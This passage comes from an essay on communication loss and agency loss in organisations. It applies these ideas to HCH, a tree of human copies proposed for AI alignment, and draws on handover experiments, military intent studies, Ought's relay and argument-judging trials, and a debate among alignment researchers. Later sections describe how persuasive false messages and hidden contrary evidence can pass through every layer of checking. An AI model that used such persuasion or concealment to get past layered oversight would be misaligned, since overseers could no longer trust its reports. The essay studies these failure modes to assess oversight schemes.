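Williamson's formula could be used to multiply these losses over a hierarchy. If each of four handovers kept 64% of the level and 10% of the reliability, the last person would receive 17% of the level and 0.01% of the reliability. These figures are only an illustration, because every speaker in the experiment had heard the original message rather than a retelling. In a chain, losses might be smaller after the first handover, since the second person would start from a shorter message, which is easier to remember, and it might contain just the parts that anyone would keep. Losses might also be larger, because the first person had left out the reasons that made the message make sense.

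Researchers in British hospitals have tested longer chains. Pothier and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover*, had nurses pass on information about twelve simulated patients through five successive handovers. Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, did much the same with junior doctors. Both groups compared speech alone, speech with the receiver taking notes, and speech with a printed sheet.

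| Information left after five handovers | Nurses | Junior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | None (all gone after three) | 2.5% |
| Speech and notes | 31% | 85.5% |
| Speech and a printed sheet | Nearly all | 99% |

If the doctors lost a constant fraction at each handover, they kept 48% per handover with speech alone, 97% with notes and 99.8% with the printed sheet. On the same assumption, the nurses who took notes kept 79%. The staff had the same task throughout and no reason to care less about the patients when they had no pen, so α can range from under a half to almost one while goals stay the same. The difference between the nurses and the doctors with notes is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a constant of human nature, especially since both studies were small.

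A printed sheet helps mostly because it bypasses the chain. The fifth doctor reads what the first one read, so it doesn't matter what the three in between forgot. Pointers do the same for copies in HCH. A sheet works well when the important facts are known in advance and fit on a page, as they do for a dozen invented patients, but less well when the reader has to find the two lines that matter in a thick file. An official Australian review, *Clinical Handover Literature Review*, lists information overload and overlong handovers as risks, as well as relying on speech alone.

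A fixed list of topics is a simpler remedy, similar to the red reminder in the forecasting experiment. In *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, a trial at a children's emergency department, ambulance crews began to cover topics in a set order when handing over patients. Fifteen minutes after a handover, the doctors remembered 8.85 key items on average, up from 7.60 before the change. Something else may also have improved between the two periods, but a gain of 16% is believable. It is also modest, given that the doctors and crews presumably all wanted the children to recover.

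### Messages to oneself

Everyone in these experiments was writing or speaking to somebody else. The closest anyone has come to testing communication between copies of the same person is having people read messages they wrote themselves.

Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer (1968), in *"Inner Speech" and "External Speech"*, asked people to name colours. Some chose names that would help another person pick out the right colour, and others chose names for their own later use. When the participants later matched names to colours, they did best with names they had chosen for themselves. With other people's names, they did better if the names had been chosen to help another person.

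Fussell and Krauss (1989) repeated the idea with meaningless line drawings, in *The Effects of Intended Audience on Message Production and Comprehension*. People wrote shorter and more figurative descriptions for themselves than for others. Later they tried to identify the drawings from descriptions of three kinds, with roughly these results:

| Description | Drawings identified correctly |
|---|---|
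| The reader's own, written for herself | 86% |
| Another person's, written for someone else to read | 60% |
| Another person's, written for that person's own use | 49% |

The first and last rows involve the same kind of note and differ only in the relation between writer and reader, which makes a difference of 37 percentage points. Telling the writer that a stranger will read the description adds 11 points. If copies understood one another as well as people understand their own notes, their error rate would be 14%, compared with 40% for cooperative strangers, a reduction of about two thirds.

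Some of those 37 points are compression loss, which the formula for shared background covers, rather than translation loss. Suppose a woman labels a drawing "my aunt's hat". A stranger who pictures the wrong sort of hat has misread the label, which is translation loss. If he has no idea what the aunt wears, the loss is compression loss, because the label is too short for him, though it is long enough for someone who knows the aunt.

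A later self also has an advantage over a copy, because she saw the drawings and may remember looking at one and thinking of the hat. A copy at another node has the same aunt but never had that experience, and copies mostly need to explain recent experiences to one another.

Another study by Fussell and Krauss, *Understanding Friends and Strangers* (1989), gives some idea of how much this could matter. People wrote descriptions for a particular friend, and the friends did only slightly better with them than strangers did. Friends share some of their past but not the moment of writing. Much of a later self's success may come from remembering that moment, in which case copies would do a good deal worse than 86%. But two friends share far less than two copies do, so copies might still do much better than friends. A later self has also had time to forget, while a copy is as close to the writer's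 state of mind as anyone could be without sharing the last fifteen minutes.

The percentages come from tests with meaningless drawings, which the researchers chose because people have no standard names for them. Everyone would make fewer errors with ordinary English. But the participants could choose the best match from the whole set of drawings, whereas a copy who receives a subquestion gets no list of possible meanings.

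The shorter notes also suggest that people who expect to be understood write less. If H thinks of the reader as herself, she may write the kind of private note that worked best for its author and worst for everyone else. She would do better to write as if to an intelligent person who has known her all her life but has been out of the room.

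## Field studies of organisations

People who name colours or retell a forecast in an experiment have little reason to distort the message. Employees of a working organisation have budgets and careers to protect, so when something goes wrong, misunderstanding and self-interest are usually both possible causes. To separate them, a researcher needs a situation in which a confused person and a selfish one would act differently.

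### Waste that benefits nobody

*Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) compares what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods. It calls waste active if the deciding official benefits from it, as with a bribe, and passive if he doesn't, as with red tape.

Accounts do not show whether a public body's overpayment is passive, with no gain to the purchasing officer, or active, with the officer profiting from it. The arrival of a national procurement agency, which gave public bodies an alternative to their usual suppliers, offered a way to tell the two apart. Suppose two hospitals each pay €120 for an office chair that the agency offers at €100. The purchasing officer at the first hospital has never found a cheaper supplier, while the officer at the second secretly receives €10 from the supplier for every chair. The first officer will be glad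 to buy from the agency, but the second will find a reason to stay with his supplier because he would lose his €10 by switching. If the bodies that pay the most are also the most likely to turn to the agency, their overpayment is therefore probably passive.

Bandiera and colleagues estimate that 83% of total waste is passive and 17% is active. In their 2008 working paper, they also report that the central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, with local government in between.

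Passive waste is a much broader category than communication loss, so the 83% does not measure communication loss alone. An officer who is bad at negotiating would overpay even if she had every relevant fact. Another officer may not care what the hospital pays. She accepts the first offer to avoid an afternoon of phone calls, and when the agency's catalogue arrives she uses it because that is quicker still. The test classifies her waste as passive, but it is agency loss, because an officer who shared the hospital's goals would have made the calls.

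Red tape is harder to classify. Governments write many of their purchasing rules to prevent bribery, and they could drop those rules if they trusted every official to share their goals. The losses these rules cause are therefore agency loss too, even when the official who follows them is honest.

Communication loss may well be a small part of the 83%, because an order for a hundred ordinary chairs is hard to misunderstand. The estimate also comes from comparing public bodies with each other, so it excludes any waste they all share. It is good evidence that officials can waste a lot of money without profiting from it, but weak evidence of how well they understand their instructions.

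Frigo and Mocetti (2025), in *The effects of digitalization on the functioning of the public sector*, found that Italian authorities awarded contracts significantly faster after moving their purchasing online. The benefits were largest in local authorities that had been more opaque, perhaps because online tenders make favouritism harder, and in those with better-qualified staff. The first of these patterns points to self-interest and the second to skill, but the researchers don't estimate how much of the improvement came from each.

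### Officials who disagree with the president

Elections can change whether officials share their leaders' goals, even when the officials themselves stay the same. Democratic-leaning US federal employees came to work under an administration they disagreed with in 2017, as Republican-leaning employees had in 2009. According to the news report *Study finds the cost of partisanship among federal workers* (2021), cost overruns on federal contracts are about 8% higher when the official in charge is politically opposed to the president.

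The 8% applies to the overrun, not the whole contract, so a $100,000 overrun would become $108,000. A new president doesn't change what an official knows about buildings, so this comparison isolates goals better than the Italian one. It also matches the question about copies, because it compares more and less agreement about goals while communication stays limited.

But the remaining $100,000 isn't all communication loss. Some of it may come from a rise in the price of steel, and some from agency loss, because an official who voted for the president still has goals of her own, such as getting home on time.

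Economists have worried more about effort than about political disagreement. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates used surveys, observational studies and administrative records to examine whether American officials work, shirk or undermine policy. They portray officials as mostly hard-working and found that supervisors' power to coerce them did little to explain this. The nature of the job, colleagues and the members of the public whom the officials served mattered more. This fits poorly with models like that of Calvo and Wellisz, in which people work only because a supervisor might catch them shirking. If most officials work hard anyway, giving them the same goals as their leaders would add less effort than those models imply.

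People who work hard can still cause agency loss. A social worker devoted to her clients may stay late to approve benefits that the ministry wanted to cut. Officials can also withhold effort for political reasons. Wirsching (2023) argues that those with strong unions and secure jobs can slow down together to pressure politicians who disagree with them. Her evidence combines New York police response times to emergency calls with city council members' preferences.

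A milder case is closer to HCH. *The Pro-Social Motivations of Police Officers* (2020) reports that officers make fewer arrests late in a shift, and fewer still when they have a second job to go to afterwards. It attributes this to the officers' preferences rather than to fatigue or departmental policy. Yet it also estimates that officers care a great deal about the public value of their work, and that money doesn't meaningfully distort what they do. An officer who lets a minor offence go near the end of his shift may want what the department wants, but he is the one who would have to stay and do the paperwork. He is in much the same position as the copy who stopped reading the caterer's contract.

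### Orders that meet a surprise

Armies have studied communication loss more directly. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) compares military command to air traffic control and nuclear control rooms, where a distant supervisor also works through people on the spot. The supervisor's plans can't cover every situation, so these people have to adapt the plans to what they think the supervisor would want. US Army commanders add a statement of intent to their orders to help subordinates do this.

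Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* tested how well commanders communicate their intent in four active-duty battalions, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief the battalion commander on them.

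An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from carrying out their missions, though they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the companies had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders gave their responses, and he judged whether they matched what he expected.

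The company commander's decision matched what his battalion commander wanted in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. Three of the 17 were luck, because the company commander had misread the situation but happened to choose what his superior wanted. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the rate falls to 34%. Williamson's α measures whether subordinates satisfy a superior's intentions for any reason, including luck, so only the three substantially different decisions should be excluded, which gives 14 of 32, or 44%. With so few cases, any of these rates could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

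These rates also cover only surprises. As Shattuck points out, nobody needs the statement of intent while the battle goes to plan. If, for illustration, one decision in five involved a surprise and subordinates carried out the rest exactly as ordered, a match rate of 44% would give an α of about 0.89. An organisation could therefore have a high α and still fail more often than not when events depart from the plan.

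According to Shattuck, the battalion commanders' statements contained enough information for a good response, so most of the trouble lay with the company commanders who read them. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't refer to the statement. Some kept to their assigned mission even though an event nearby had put the battalion's larger aims at risk. Others ignored reports about the enemy or refused to act until they knew more. One moved his unit when there was no time to do so, which is a lack of skill rather than communication loss. In some cases the battalion commander and company commander disagreed about the meaning of a technical term such as "delay", which is translation loss.

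None of these officers had an obvious private reason to fail, although an officer who waits for more information may be protecting himself from blame. So conflicting goals probably explain only a small part of the mismatches.

Copies would do better at this test because they would agree on what "delay" means, and a copy in charge would know whether the copy below her tends to wait when unsure. But some of the improvement would be worthless. If neither knew how long it takes to move a company, both would choose the same impossible manoeuvre, and their answers would count as a match.

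The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not seem to match more often. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from ordinary familiarity, but the result fits Fussell and Krauss's finding that friends understand one another's descriptions only slightly better than strangers do.

### Numbers travel further than methods

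Shattuck tested a single handover. In Ouchi's retail department data, described earlier, control by results was passed down through several levels with much less loss than control over how people work.

One explanation is that results are easier to communicate than methods. A sales target means much the same to a director as to a shop assistant, and takes seconds to pass on. Explaining the right way to treat a hesitant customer takes longer. If this explanation is right, a request for a price would stay intact through many handovers in a tree of copies, but a request to advise the couple tactfully might not.

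But Ouchi measured whether managers at different levels used the same kind of control, and they can do that without carrying out the wishes of the people at the top. In 1975, Ouchi and Maguire studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and found evidence that managers use output control when they need to provide legitimate proof of performance, and behaviour control when they know which actions lead to good results and can therefore give instructions. A manager who has to prove her worth with figures will ask her subordinates for figures, and they will ask theirs. The clinic manager who took patients off the waiting list to improve her numbers would look like a case of perfect transmission in such data.

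Opinions also differ between levels of a hierarchy. Gibson, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2019), in *The Hierarchical Erosion Effect*, asked more than 4,200 employees at four levels of 38 business units to rate eight of their employers' practices. The lower people were in the hierarchy, the less favourable their ratings. The gap was smaller where executives shared strategic information widely, which suggests that poor communication causes some of it.

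Gibson and colleagues emphasise loyalty in explaining the gap. Employees near the bottom often identify with their own team rather than with the whole company, and people tend to overlook the faults of a group they identify with. That could give the levels different goals as well as different opinions. The people who live with a practice every day may also know better than the executives how badly it works, in which case the gap measures the executives' ignorance. Units with a smaller gap grew faster, but growth may also make employees more content.

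### Seventy agreements

A programme can fail even when nearly everyone involved supports it. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky examined a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, which had produced few jobs after several years. They counted 70 agreements that the parties had to reach. If each agreement has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all 70 is 49%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 2.8%. The calculation multiplies across agreements in the same way that Williamson's multiplies across levels of a hierarchy.

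The supporters in Oakland did not share goals in the sense used here. An official can sincerely want more jobs in the city and still prefer to spend the week on another project, or object to another agency taking the lead. Someone with exactly the same goals as the top would weigh those considerations as the top does. Some of the failed agreements in the calculation are therefore agency loss, even though nobody opposes the programme. Others, such as a delay while a lawyer checks the rules, could happen among people who agree about everything.

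Bowen replied in 1982 that the same probability theory gives much better odds once people can respond to a refusal. They can ask again, settle several agreements in one package, start a bandwagon so that early agreements make later ones likelier, or reduce the programme so that it needs fewer agreements. With a starting figure of 95%, the arithmetic looks like this:

| What the programme's supporters do | Chance of reaching every agreement |
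|---|---|
| Seek 70 separate agreements, with one attempt at each | 2.8% |
| Ask once more after each refusal | 84% |
| Combine the 70 into ten packages, each with a 95% chance | 60% |
| Win the first ten at 95% each, after which the other 60 have a 99.9% chance each | 56% |
| Cut the programme down to 20 agreements | 36% |

A second request is so effective in this table because the table treats every refusal as chance. If half of the refusals are firm, so that 2.5% of the parties will always say no, asking again raises the chance of success to only about 16%.

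Alexander (1989) reviewed the evidence for the probabilities and found no empirical basis for them. He concluded that the paradox depends on the model's assumptions and computations, and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. He suggested that success may even require organisations to depend on one another, whereas multiplying the probabilities makes every dependence another chance to fail. The calculation is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmes fail, though it shows how much depends on whether people can try again.

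The arithmetic applies to copies of H on any task that fails if a single subanswer is wrong, even though copies don't need one another's permission. H can easily ask another copy, but copies often repeat one another's mistakes, so the 16% is a better guide than the 84%. Rewording the question would probably help H more than asking it again.

### Losses that organisations already prevent

All these studies measured the losses that remained after the organisations had taken precautions. The company commanders had already briefed their superiors on their orders, which should have exposed the worst misunderstandings. Shattuck recommended his simulation as an inexpensive form of training, and later studies of an army that adopted it would presumably find less communication loss.

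Precautions against selfishness can also hide agency loss. If a hospital spends 5% of its budget on auditors and loses another 1% to padded bills, its visible agency loss is 1%, but with shared goals it could save nearly all of the 6%. Another hospital may pass on instructions almost perfectly because its managers spend a third of the week in meetings, most of which would still be needed if everyone shared the same goals. Small companies are a useful comparison because they usually have fewer auditors and fewer meetings. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has drawn on his observations of them in the dispute about HCH.

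Researchers also have to infer people's goals from what they do. The Italian test would make a purchasing officer look corrupt for keeping an expensive local supplier, even if the reason was same-day delivery. An officer who refused a bribe out of fear of the police would look honest. Even if researchers knew everyone's goals, the shares of the loss attributed to communication and to agency would still depend on which cause they removed first, as with the hospital's budget form.

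Managers also choose what to delegate. A chief executive who can't explain what she wants from a difficult negotiation will probably conduct it herself, so it won't appear in any study of how well subordinates carry out instructions. H, however, has to hand parts of any task that takes longer than fifteen minutes to her copies, including the parts she finds hardest to explain. A value of α from a firm whose managers delegate only what they can explain would be too high for her tree, even if the employees shared all of the firm's goals.

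## Cooperating question-answerers and the dispute over copies

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought divided hard questions among volunteers who each had little time or saw only a small part of the question. None of them had a budget or a career to protect, so these experiments come closer to isolating communication loss than most field studies. But the volunteers were different people with different skills. Alignment researchers later disagreed about what the volunteers' difficulties mean for a tree of copies.

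### Ten minutes each

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment in which programmers took turns working on a problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes he had to stop, and a second player took over his notes and code. The players kept handing over the work like this until one of them computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

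The players solved four of 40 problems. Goldhaber and Evans count 103 volunteers, while an earlier report, Ought (2018), counts 98 volunteers and 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many chains therefore stopped before using as much time as one person might, so some of the 36 failures were unfinished work. One answer was wrong by only a hundred-millionth.

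The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Their program recorded which digits it had used, but one faulty line failed to mark off the first digit, and that line was still there when the last player finished. Writing it was an ordinary mistake, which is neither communication loss nor agency loss. But each new player spent nearly all of his ten-minute turn understanding the problem and the code before he could look for mistakes. Most of the damage was therefore communication loss, because a player who knew at once what the earlier players knew could have spent the whole turn searching.

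One player said that the notes sometimes ran to ten pages without a clear next step, and that reading them took the whole turn. Players made progress most easily when someone had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The same player said that the relay felt much like returning to one's own project after a break. If so, copies of one person would have had similar trouble. They would be slightly worse off than a person returning to her own project, because they would never have seen the work before.

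Longer explanations don't always help. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people took turns finding better ways to use a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early.

John Wentworth heard a bleaker account from a participant, and he remembered the time limit as about five minutes. The participant said that players kept repeating one another's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. A tree of copies has no such person, because if H can't solve the problem alone in the time she has, none of her copies can.

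The organisers drew a weaker conclusion than Wentworth did. Goldhaber and Evans said only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Goldhaber added that the trouble could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

A second set of trials looked more like HCH. Ought built a web application called Mosaic, in which people split a question into subquestions and others answered them. Seven to ten participants met online for an hour at a time, mostly to answer reading comprehension questions from an American university entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. A twelvefold delay does not matter in the abstract version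 of HCH, where labour is free and answers arrive instantly. The correctness of the final answer does matter there, and Ought's next experiment measured it.

### One step of an argument

In 2020 Ought reported an experiment on arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert from Ought's staff read a whole review and wrote a claim about it. She had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. She then built a case for the claim from short quotations, whether it was true or false. A second expert chose other quotations to undermine her case.

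Judges who had not read the review saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. At depth 0 they saw the claim alone. At depth 1 they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of quotations for it and up to 200 against it. At depth 2 the expert had divided the case into subclaims. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step.

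The main analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Several judges rated each step, and the researchers chose a rule for combining the ratings separately for each depth, after seeing the data. They looked for the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

| What the argument contained | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
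|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 0.55 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 0.65 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 0.69 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

(The first two rows include two extra arguments that had too few judgments at depth 2.)

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the accuracy at depth 2 is modest. It also depends on the rule, since accuracy was between 55% and 67% with three other rules that Ought tried at depth 2. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is about two claims in fifty, too few to show that dividing the argument further helped. Judges at depth 2 could also see more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims in place of 200 characters of quotations.

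### How short quotations misled the judges

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from a review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who saw only these might well think the activists were teenagers, but the reviewer was mocking immature people in their twenties. Other remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had already graduated from college.

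Ought found this pattern in many of the arguments. A short quotation made a false claim seem more than 60% likely, while the whole review made it seem less than 10% likely. The second expert often couldn't find a reply within 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the context that countered the quotation was spread over a review of about 5,000 characters.

This is compression loss, because the second expert had read the review and knew that the claim was false, but the judges saw too little of the review to find out. If the judges had known the whole review without spending time on it, most would have corrected their answers. Some true claims failed for the same reason. One review has a long paragraph about the small humiliations that a decent woman suffers before she finally snaps. The paragraph is favorable to the film when read in full, but no single sentence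 shows this.

Other errors were errors of judgment. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film had a political message and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread, but not that he was excited because of the message. He admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap even though they had all the information they needed to notice it.

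Even here, better communication would have helped. The second expert could see that evidence was missing, but she could reply only with quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that. Her silence about the missing evidence was communication loss, unlike the judges' oversight.

To study the errors in detail, Ought used a rule under which the judges wrongly accepted nine arguments and wrongly rejected twelve. Overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the wrong acceptances. In eight of the wrong rejections, the experts had made a mistake, such as writing an ambiguous claim. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Limits on the message alone can't explain this disagreement, since every judge had the same words. Copies of one judge would probably disagree much less, but they would share that judge's mistakes.

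For each false claim, an expert who knew it was false had to argue for it anyway. The copies in HCH are supposed to share a goal, so they would not do this on purpose. The true claims are therefore a better guide to communication loss, although a second expert argued against those too. Under the rule in the table, the judges at depth 2 rejected 14 of 24 true claims, many of them because the rule was designed to let few false claims through.

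Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai replied that they did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned.

### Shared goals and free labour

The larger dispute began in 2022, after Wentworth attacked factored cognition. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argued that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, so good intentions can't be what bureaucracies lack. He warned readers that these were his intuitions and that his considered opinion was less harsh.

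Dai thought Wentworth was relying too much on intuitions about human institutions. He had studied economic theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources, and he said they all depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models would disappear. HCH also has unlimited free labour, and Dai asked why this and shared goals together would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations. He was "pretty skeptical" of HCH himself, for several reasons, but he thought Wentworth was too confident.

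Team theory refutes Dai's general claim, since its models have losses even though everybody shares a goal. His question about free labour is harder to answer. Wentworth replied that if extra coordinators stayed useful, firms would hire them until they were the largest part of the budget, yet few firms spend that much on them. He took this as a sign that extra coordinators soon stop helping, but he also gave two reasons to doubt it. Good coordinators are very expensive, and managers may avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence. The second reason is a form of agency loss, which shared goals would remove. So the small number of coordinators in real firms is weak evidence about a tree of copies.

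His other evidence came from start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked. The employees seemed to want the same thing and did not try to claim undeserved credit, yet the companies had plenty of coordination problems. This is more relevant than evidence from a large bureaucracy, though it is one man's impression. The employees also had different skills and cost money, so copies might avoid some of these problems.

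### Good places to divide a task

Wentworth's main explanation is that good interfaces are scarce. An interface is a place where a task can be split so that little information has to pass between the parts. Car makers can buy tyres from another firm because a few measurements describe the tyre they need. Wentworth thinks people rarely find such places, and that anyone who could find them reliably would make a lot of money.

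Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. Only the owner knows what she wants, and only the lawyer knows the law. Even if both are honest and try hard, he expects their contract to be worse than one written by an owner who was also an expert in contract law. The difference is communication loss, because the two of them together know everything that the expert owner knows.

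Copying the owner would remove this interface, but only because no copy would know the law. The copies would understand one another very well, but they would write a bad contract. If one of them spent her fifteen minutes reading about contract law, the interface would return because she would know something the others didn't.

An engineer who joined the discussion described a similar problem in design teams. Ten people can design a better device than one, but they have to explain things to one another constantly, until each understands much of what the others do. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a change to the software, which only someone who understands both will see. He expected a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. His argument doesn't depend on his colleagues' goals, and copies with fifteen minutes each would be in the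 same position as the 100 people.

Free labour lets H try many ways of dividing a question, but she then has to decide which answer is best. Wentworth points out that this is hard without the relevant background knowledge. H's difficulty is communication loss only if another copy has that knowledge.

### Prices among people who trust each other

Dai thought that much of the trouble in human institutions comes from everyone having a reason to claim too much credit. Wentworth replied that assigning credit also conveys information. For example, a builder learns from a high price for steel that steel is valuable elsewhere, and he would need to know this even if he and the steelmaker wanted the same thing.

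A member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong supported him with an example from a shared house. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules, such as whether they could eat takeaway food after heating it in the oven for twenty minutes. Later they replaced the rules with a tax of $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They based the rate on the value they placed on their own lives and the harm an infection would do to the household.

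Someone who wanted to go to a party with a 1 in 5,000 chance of infection would pay $200 and could decide for herself whether the party was worth that. Even though everyone trusted the others to report their risks honestly, the tax saved a lot of negotiation.

The tax rate of $1 reduced communication loss because each housemate could learn from it how much the others minded a given risk, which she could not have known otherwise. The payment reduced agency loss because it gave her a reason to take that into account. If the housemates had all cared about one another as much as about themselves, they could have dropped the payment, but they would still have needed the rate.

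The same person described how colleagues sometimes named a price for staying late or moving a desk. The price was often higher than the asker expected, because the request had a drawback the asker hadn't thought of. Dai accepted this but added that people with different interests also have a reason to misstate their price, so some worthwhile trades don't happen. Shared goals would remove that part of the loss.

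Copies of H already know how much she minds a late meeting, so they would need prices less than colleagues do. But they don't know how important a particular subquestion is to the whole task, and a number could help with that. In Mosaic, Ought gave each question a time budget, and a participant who wrote a subquestion could pass on part of it. A copy given two minutes can guess that H wants a rough figure. Where labour is free, the number would have to represent how much of H's reading time the answer is worth.

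### Persuasive mistakes

Hubinger's worry about catchy ideas, mentioned earlier, also came up in this debate. Wentworth imagined a copy far down the tree who ignores her subquestion and answers that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If her argument is persuasive, the copy above her passes it on, and so does the next. A large tree produces many such messages, and at every level the most persuasive ones are the most likely to move up. So even if every copy along the way is honest, the message that reaches the top may be extremely persuasive whether or not it is true.

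When a copy passes on a false alarm, this is communication loss, because she wants to help and would stop the alarm if she knew what the evidence really was. But copying makes the problem worse, because the copies all react as H would. If a false message has to convince ten readers in a row, ten strangers who react independently will stop many such messages, whereas a message that convinces one copy will convince all ten.

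| Share of people whom the false message would convince | Chance that ten strangers all pass it on | Chance that ten copies all pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% | 80% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |

In a tree with five subquestions per copy and ten handovers, there are almost ten million copies at the bottom. If one in a million of them raises a false alarm that would convince half of all people, there are about ten such alarms. If the tree were made up of strangers, they would almost certainly stop all ten. If it were made up of copies that all reacted identically, about five alarms would convince every copy above them, though short reports might not have room for all five. Real copies would fall somewhere between these two cases, because each reads the alarm alongside different material.

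H could tell her copies to answer only what she asks. That would stop the false alarms, but it would also stop a copy looking up wine prices from mentioning that the caterer had gone bankrupt.

Wentworth did not think this problem would cripple a society of his own copies, because they would be watching for it. He was much less hopeful about societies of most other people's copies. He suspected that most people believe a society of themselves would work unusually well, and that most of them are wrong. He was more optimistic about copies who could run experiments. For example, they could phone the caterer to find out whether he had gone bankrupt, however persuasive the message about him was.

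### Hiding what doesn't fit

Dai's strongest point was that observations of real institutions can't show what would happen if nobody had a reason to distort anything. Wentworth answered that some distortion is a reflex. People tend to hide evidence against their own answers, avoid tests that might prove those answers wrong and blame mistakes on others. He expected people in HCH to do the same. A claim also spreads more easily when its author has left out the evidence against it, which makes persuasive mistakes even more likely to be selected.

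For example, suppose the copy checking the caterer's contract reports that nothing in it could raise the price, then finds a clause that could. If she keeps quiet because she thinks the clause is too minor to matter to the couple, this is communication loss, and explaining their finances to her would fix it. If she knows the clause matters but keeps quiet because she hates being wrong, it is agency loss by the test for doubtful cases, even though she may still sincerely want the couple to have a good wedding.

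The reflex counts against the assumption that copies share the same goals. Copying H doesn't remove the reflex, because every copy has H's pride.

In the basic version of HCH, a copy answers one question and is never asked about it again, so she has no earlier answer to defend. She might still form a view by page five of a document and pay too little attention to page twenty. In versions where others can return to the same copy, she has a record to protect. Wentworth noted that those versions bring back the ordinary pressures of an institution.

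### Less politics, but explaining is still hard

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought bureaucracies were a poor guide to how copies would behave, because typical employees did not seem to him to be aligned with their organisation's purpose. He was imagining an AI system that is just trying to do the task, but he expected less politics even among copies who kept their human desires. His argument is about agency loss. Copying should remove much of that loss, since identical people have fewer factions to join, but it does not remove the reflexes that Wentworth described.

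Shah's second argument is about communication. A company that wants 1,000 employees to follow an elaborate procedure has to train all of them. If the workers are copies, one can learn the procedure before being copied, so the amount of training doesn't depend on the number of copies. Wentworth accepted this argument, but he thought that anyone who relied on it should make it central to the proposal and test it on people now.

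Experience with Mosaic suggests that such procedures matter. Ought found that its participants had no settled answer to simple questions, such as whether to use up a time budget or return whatever they couldn't use well. Copies of H would all start with the same answer. H could also learn in advance to ask how certain an answer is, but no procedure learned in advance could include what another copy found out five minutes ago.

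Shah also pointed out that if each copy can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of the training that aims at HCH would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ members, about 10³⁰. He thought such an organisation could use strategies that no human one could. Wentworth replied that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one would need a reason to expect the trend to reverse. Neither man had evidence from anything near that size. Shah's last point was that governments and the public impose rules on large organisations, which they would presumably not do to a tree of copies. But an organisation without copies would get the same benefit if outsiders stopped imposing those rules.

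Shah was much less optimistic about ten-minute turns. Before anyone had played the relay, he predicted that a problem about cubes that might take one person five hours would take a relay more than 50 times as long, or some 1,500 players. He wrote that explaining things is difficult even "between two copies of me" when only one of them knows the answer, and much harder between different people. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer himself, which is close to what Wentworth's informant described.

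Shah therefore believed that copies have a large advantage over strangers, but that a good deal of compression loss would remain. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic about the relay if each person had thirty minutes. He expected a group of his own copies to do far better than he could alone if they had time to get used to a procedure and improve it. Wentworth likewise thought that a small team of his own copies would do much better than he would. They disagreed mostly about whether copies would keep this advantage in a very large tree where each member has only a few minutes.

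### Pointers and deliberately short messages

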